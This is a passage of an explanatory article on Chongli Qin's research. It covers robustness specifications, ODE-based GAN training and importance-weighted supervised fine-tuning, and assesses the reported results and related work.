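Qin was more hesitant about long-term risks, saying "my imagination fails me" when she tried to think much further ahead. She called these risks equally important, but said she preferred near-term problems because she could write formulas for them and train networks accordingly.

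### Requirements that are hard to write down

Specification-driven machine learning works only if someone can state the requirement precisely. This is easy for pixel noise because the difference between two images is a set of numbers. It is harder for honesty and fairness, which have no agreed formula. Even a simple rule may hold for one task and not another. Skin colour should make no difference to a smile detector, for example, but a system that detects jaundice has to use it.

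Nobody in the audience raised this objection with Qin directly, but she conceded much of it in her answers to other questions. She said it is very difficult to decide what should affect a prediction, and that examples such as coloured digits are only a starting point. On fairness, she said her group would take a definition from someone who knew the subject better and train the network to satisfy it. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves the hardest part, defining fairness, to someone else.

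Her broader reply was that metrics "will always be flawed", so developers should expect to keep revising their specifications. She said they should first test for known requirements, then release the system on a small scale, see what goes wrong, write new specifications and try a slightly larger release. In her view, no one can be sure before deployment that they have tested enough.

Starting with a small release is good advice for faults that appear often and do little harm at first. It helps less with rare failures, which a small release can miss just as a test set can. It also will not reveal an attacker who waits for the full release.

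Resistance to small perturbations may also not be a good measure of safety, and some of the evidence comes from Qin's own work. When Qin and colleagues raised the perturbation radius on ImageNet to 16/255, every method they tested had a robust accuracy below 8%. The altered images appeared to have parts of other objects laid over the original, so the changes were no longer imperceptible. They concluded that what should count as "robustness for ImageNet" needed debate. Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar problem on CIFAR-10 at half that radius.

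*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concludes that a network that passes a test of adversarial robustness may still categorize images differently from people. The study used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, which were also used to generate the test images, and 17 other robust classifiers.

Robustness to small perturbations is still worth studying as a minimum requirement. A classifier isn't safe to rely on in a car if an invisible change can make it mistake one object for another, however well it does otherwise. Qin made a similar argument when she said that self-driving cars need robust classifiers, and she presented robustness as only one specification among many. Her GPT-2 example shows why the others matter, because the model produced prejudiced text in response to ordinary, unperturbed prompts.

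## Generative models, then independent research on fine-tuning

Qin and her colleagues used faces generated by StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), to train a robust smile detector. A GAN consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives a real or generated image and outputs the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two kinds apart and the generator to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. If training succeeds, the networks reach an equilibrium at which the generated images match the real ones and the discriminator does no better than chance.

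In practice this often went wrong. Image quality could swing wildly, or improve for a while and then get worse. Many researchers blamed gradient descent, the standard training procedure, and modified it or restricted the networks to compensate. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020), Qin, Wu and colleagues more narrowly blamed the crude steps that gradient descent takes.

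### Following the curve

Gradient descent measures the slope, takes a step downhill and repeats. As the steps shrink towards zero, the path becomes a smooth curve that a differential equation describes. Euler's method, the simplest way to solve such an equation approximately, takes straight steps along the current slope, so it works badly when the path bends.

A game with two numbers shows the problem. One player controls x and tries to make xy small, while the other controls y and tries to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither can gain by moving. In the smooth flow, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so the point (x, y) circles the solution at a constant distance. With steps of size h, the players instead move to

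x′ = x − hy and y′ = y + hx

and squaring and adding gives

x′² + y′² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)

Each step therefore takes the players further from the solution. With h = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, or by a factor of about 1.64 over 100 steps.

In the pure xy game, even the exact flow never reaches the solution. Qin and colleagues set this game aside as a special case, because part of a discriminator's loss depends on real images but not on the generator. They added a term of this kind, which pulls one player weakly towards zero. The exact flow then spirals inwards, and its distance from the solution falls to about 14% of the starting value over the period they simulated. Euler's method, with 200 steps of size 0.2, spirals outwards to roughly seven times the starting distance. Heun's method takes a trial step, measures the slope there and averages it with the slope at the starting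 point. At the same step size, it follows the inward spiral closely.

The team proved that the exact flow of a GAN converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium where the losses curve upwards in the right way. Rotation, however fast, doesn't slow the convergence. They showed that the loss never curves downwards for common types of discriminator, but the theorem also requires one of the two players' losses to curve strictly upwards in every direction, which they had to assume.

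### Better steps and a penalty

Their method, ODE-GAN, replaces Euler's method with a more accurate solver. The best version used RK4, a classical solver that combines four slope measurements per step, and training took less than twice as long. The method also penalises the discriminator when the generator's gradient becomes large, because a discriminator that separates real and generated images perfectly can make that gradient explode. The penalty is zero at an equilibrium, so it doesn't change the solution.

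The team scored the images with Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images after an image-recognition network has processed them; lower scores are better. On CIFAR-10, ODE-GAN reached 11.85 at its best and finished at 12.50. SN-GAN, a standard method that restricts the discriminator, reached 15.97 and then worsened to 23.98. On ImageNet, at 128 by 128 pixels, ODE-GAN's best score was 26.16, against 37.05 for SN-GAN. The gap was wider with a larger network, at 22.29 against 45.62. However, the team found that training on ImageNet was more prone to numerical breakdown.

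The losses also stayed close to their equilibrium values. At equilibrium, the discriminator can only guess, so it gives every image a probability of ½ of being real. Its loss is then log 4 and the generator's is log 2. With Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, the discriminator's loss kept falling and the generator's kept rising.

These results show that the method works, but they don't isolate crude steps as the cause of the instability. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, Euler's method with the same penalty scored 19.43, not far behind RK4's 17.66, and barely deteriorated by the end of training, though it needed steps half as large. Cutting the penalty to a tenth made a bigger difference than switching to Euler's method, raising RK4's score to 25.09. This fits the team's explanation, since the penalty reduces the error of each step, but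 the penalty may also help for other reasons. Adam with a stronger penalty reached 17.90 before worsening to 21.88, and combining Adam with RK4 didn't prevent the decline.

The bibliography page *Chongli Qin* lists no papers by her for 2021 or 2022 and two for 2023, both giving her affiliation as DeepMind. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2023) returned to the difference between steps and flows. In a bowl-shaped valley, a large step can jump over the lowest point, whereas an ordinary flow stops there. The paper's "principal flow" uses complex numbers to go around that point, so it can reproduce the oscillation and divergence of real training. The paper also used this flow to adjust the step size. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) addressed a weakness of FID, the score used for the 2020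 results. A generator that merely copies its training images gets a perfect FID of 0 when compared with those images. Even against unseen test images, the copies score better than the output of the best genuine generators. The new score places a bump of probability around each generated image and fits its width to the training images. A copy gets an extremely narrow bump, which gives almost no probability to new real images, so copying makes the score worse.

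### Leaving DeepMind

By July 2025 Qin was no longer at DeepMind. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) lists both authors' affiliation as "Independent Research" in San Francisco. Her co-author, Jost Tobias Springenberg, had also worked on the 2020 GAN paper. In a Hacker News thread named after the 2025 paper, a reader asked about the story behind it. An account named jtspringenberg replied that both authors were "no longer working for DeepMind" and called the work "purely an independent effort". Web searches found neither the date she left nor any later position, so independent research is her last documented affiliation.

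### Imitation as reinforcement learning

The 2025 paper is about two ways to train a language model further after its initial training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate chosen examples, such as worked solutions to maths problems. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. Reinforcement learning is powerful but harder to tune than SFT. Qin and Springenberg argued that SFT on filtered examples is already an approximate form of reinforcement learning.

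Write τ for a complete answer, p(τ) for the probability that the model gives it and R(τ) for its reward. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of the model's own answers:

J = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

In SFT the answers usually come from somewhere else, such as a person or another model. Let π(τ) be the probability that this source gives the answer τ. Someone then keeps the good answers and discards the rest, which amounts to a reward of 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. The average reward can be calculated from the source's answers by giving each one an importance weight:

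J = average of w(τ) R(τ), where w(τ) = p(τ) / π(τ)

If the model is twice as likely as the source to give an answer, that answer counts double. This requires the source to have some chance of producing every answer the model might give.

For any positive number w, it is true that w ≥ 1 + log w. Putting this into the formula gives

J ≥ average of R(τ) log p(τ) + a constant

The constant depends on the source and the filter but not on the model. Discarded answers have a reward of 0 and contribute nothing, so only the log-probability of the kept answers remains. SFT maximises exactly this quantity, which raises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective.

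The lower bound can be far below the real value, and it loosens as training moves the model away from the source. The two sides of the inequality are equal only when w is 1, meaning that the model and the source are equally likely to give the answer. The right-hand side is 1.69 when w is 2 and only 2.39 when w is 4, and it falls without limit as w approaches 0.

### Two levers

Qin and Springenberg illustrated the consequences with a choice between two levers. The left lever pays 1 half of the time and the right lever always pays 1, so the best strategy is always to pull the right one. The source picks a lever at random. Out of every four pulls, on average, two are on the left, of which one pays, and two are on the right, which both pay. After filtering, a third of the successful pulls are on the left and two thirds on the right. SFT copies those proportions and earns

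⅓ × ½ + ⅔ × 1 = 5/6

This is more than the 3/4 the source earns, but less than 1. SFT stops there because of the bound. A model that never pulled the left lever would earn the highest true reward, but it would give some of the kept examples a probability of 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the lower bound for that model would be minus infinity too.

Their remedy, importance weighted SFT, multiplies each example's log-probability by q(τ)/π(τ), where q is a copy of the model from slightly earlier in training. The result is still a lower bound on J and becomes exact when q matches the current model.

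In the lever game, suppose that training finishes before each update of q. The first round gives the same answer as SFT, with odds of 2 to 1 for the right lever. The weight is now ⅔ for left pulls and 4/3 for right pulls, so the next round gives odds of 4 to 1, the one after that gives 8 to 1, and so on. The average reward rises from 5/6 to 0.9 and then approaches 1. This improvement is possible because the filtered data still contain information about the failures. The left lever accounts for half of the source's pulls but only a third of its successes, so it must fail more often than the right one.

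The same feedback can also be harmful. If two answers were equally good but one appeared slightly more often in the data, repeated reweighting could lead the model to produce only that one. Long answers are also a problem because an answer's weight is the product of the weights of its tokens, or word fragments. If each of 1,000 tokens had a weight of 1.01, the answer's weight would be about 21,000. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip or smooth the weights, which makes training more stable but the bound less tight.

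They traced the bound to earlier research on reinforcement learning, including a 1997 paper by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton, and argued that researchers had made too little use of it for large models. A few months before their paper, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) had also described SFT as a special case of reward-weighted training, and warned that training a model without negative examples encourages it to stay close to the source of its data.

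### Results on reasoning and robot control

Qin and Springenberg tested the method on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model with about 32 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,000 worked solutions that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had selected from 59,000 candidates, and copied that team's training settings. Most of the scores for plain SFT come from the Muennighoff team's published results. That team had also tried making the model reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition for school students), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems).

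| Test | Before fine-tuning | Plain SFT | Plain SFT with "Wait" | Weighted SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 60.6 | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| MATH500 | 84.0 | 94.4 | 95.4 | 94.8 |

The paper's text reports a gain of up to 7% on AIME, but its table shows 10 points. If the test had 30 questions, that is 20 correct answers instead of 17, a difference that could easily be luck. On MATH500 the weighted model answered two more questions correctly than plain SFT and three fewer than the version with "Wait".

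The model card that Qin and Springenberg published with the trained model includes a less favourable result. On the first paper of AIME 2025, the weighted model scored 53.3% and the SFT model it was compared with scored 60.0%, or eight correct answers against nine if there were 15 questions. The SFT model appears to be the version with "Wait", because its other scores on the card match that version's. Over both years, that would make 28 correct answers out of 45 for the weighted model and 26 for the version with "Wait". The card has no AIME 2025 score for SFT without "Wait". The method may well help, but these tests are too small to show it.

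The theory also fits this experiment only loosely. Calculating the weights requires the probability that the source model would give each answer. According to the paper, the solutions came from Google's Gemini Flash, whose parameters are not public. Qin and Springenberg compared several similarly sized models as stand-ins, found that they gave the solutions similar overall probabilities, and chose the model they were about to train. The weights therefore measure how far the model has moved from its own starting point, not how it differs from Gemini, and the proof of the lower bound no longer strictly applies. The filter also isn't quite a reward, because Muennighoff's team selected partly for diversity and could have discarded a good solution for being too similar to others.

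In the robot-control experiments, all in simulation, Qin and Springenberg avoided the problem of the missing source because they could train a stand-in on the complete data, including the failures. Each recorded run also had a score, so they could repeat the better runs more often in the training set. They call this version SFT(Q) and tested it with and without importance weights.

The weights helped most on a walking task with data of mixed quality, where plain SFT scored 58.8, SFT(Q) 66.2 and the weighted version 75.8. On a hopping task, the quality scores used in SFT(Q) raised the result from 79.0 to 84.9, and the weights added just 0.1. The best reinforcement learning methods scored higher, with 81.8 for walking and 95.0 for hopping. When the data came from experts, all three versions of SFT performed about equally. Qin and Springenberg suggested that such data may be too uniform for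 reweighting to help.

In a simulated kitchen, where a robot must handle several objects in order, they first trained a network on partly successful runs and then fine-tuned it on a small selection of good ones. Plain SFT scored 45.6, SFT(Q) 58.2 and the weighted version 61.8, close to the 62.5 of a network trained on the full set of successful runs. Again, most of the gain came from the quality scores, and the weighted version's 3.6-point lead over SFT(Q) is within the variation between training runs.

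Qin and Springenberg acknowledged that they had tested only narrow domains, partly because experiments with large models are expensive, and that their results often fell short of the best existing models. On AIME 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 74.4% and DeepSeek's R1 79.8%. They also warned that someone could use the method with harmful examples to make a model more harmful. Their code is public as *Importance Weighted Supervised Fine Tuning (iw-SFT)*. Training the language model took about 18 hours on eight high-end chips, so other laboratories could repeat the experiment at moderate cost.

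### Objections and related work

One commenter on Hacker News objected that nearly any optimisation problem can be framed as reinforcement learning, which properly concerns an agent making a series of decisions in an environment. This is a fair point about the name, but the comparison also identifies where the imitation objective and the average reward differ, and the weights follow from that difference. Another reader noticed a mistake in an equation, and the paper now includes the missing factor, the share of answers that pass the filter. This share doesn't depend on the model, so the conclusion is unchanged.

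*On the Generalization of SFT*, a 2026 conference paper, also compares SFT with reinforcement learning, and concludes that the SFT gradient contains a "problematic reward structure" that may limit how well a model generalises. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so the gradient for a token with a probability of 1% is multiplied by 100. The proposed remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, cancels this factor by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. Qin and Springenberg's weights have a similar effect once q is close to the model, but they apply to whole answers and also divide by the source's probability. Dynamic Fine-Tuning doesn't need an estimate of the source, which was the weakest part of their language-model experiment. Both methods reduce the influence of examples to which the model assigns low probability, and these may include some of the most useful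 examples for training.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that weighting examples better can close the gap with reinforcement learning. They tested several explanations for why reinforcement learning often beats training on a fixed dataset, and found most support for one that applies when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A simple checker can then be learned from relatively little data, and reinforcement learning only has to search among models that do well by that checker. Importance weighted SFT can extract more from the examples it is given, but it has no checker for new answers. If Swamy and colleagues are right, it therefore misses much of the advantage of reinforcement learning.

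Other researchers have continued to modify SFT directly. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from the same reward-weighted view of the problem. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *PriFT* (2026), which uses a model's original training to guide fine-tuning, both cite Qin and Springenberg's paper.
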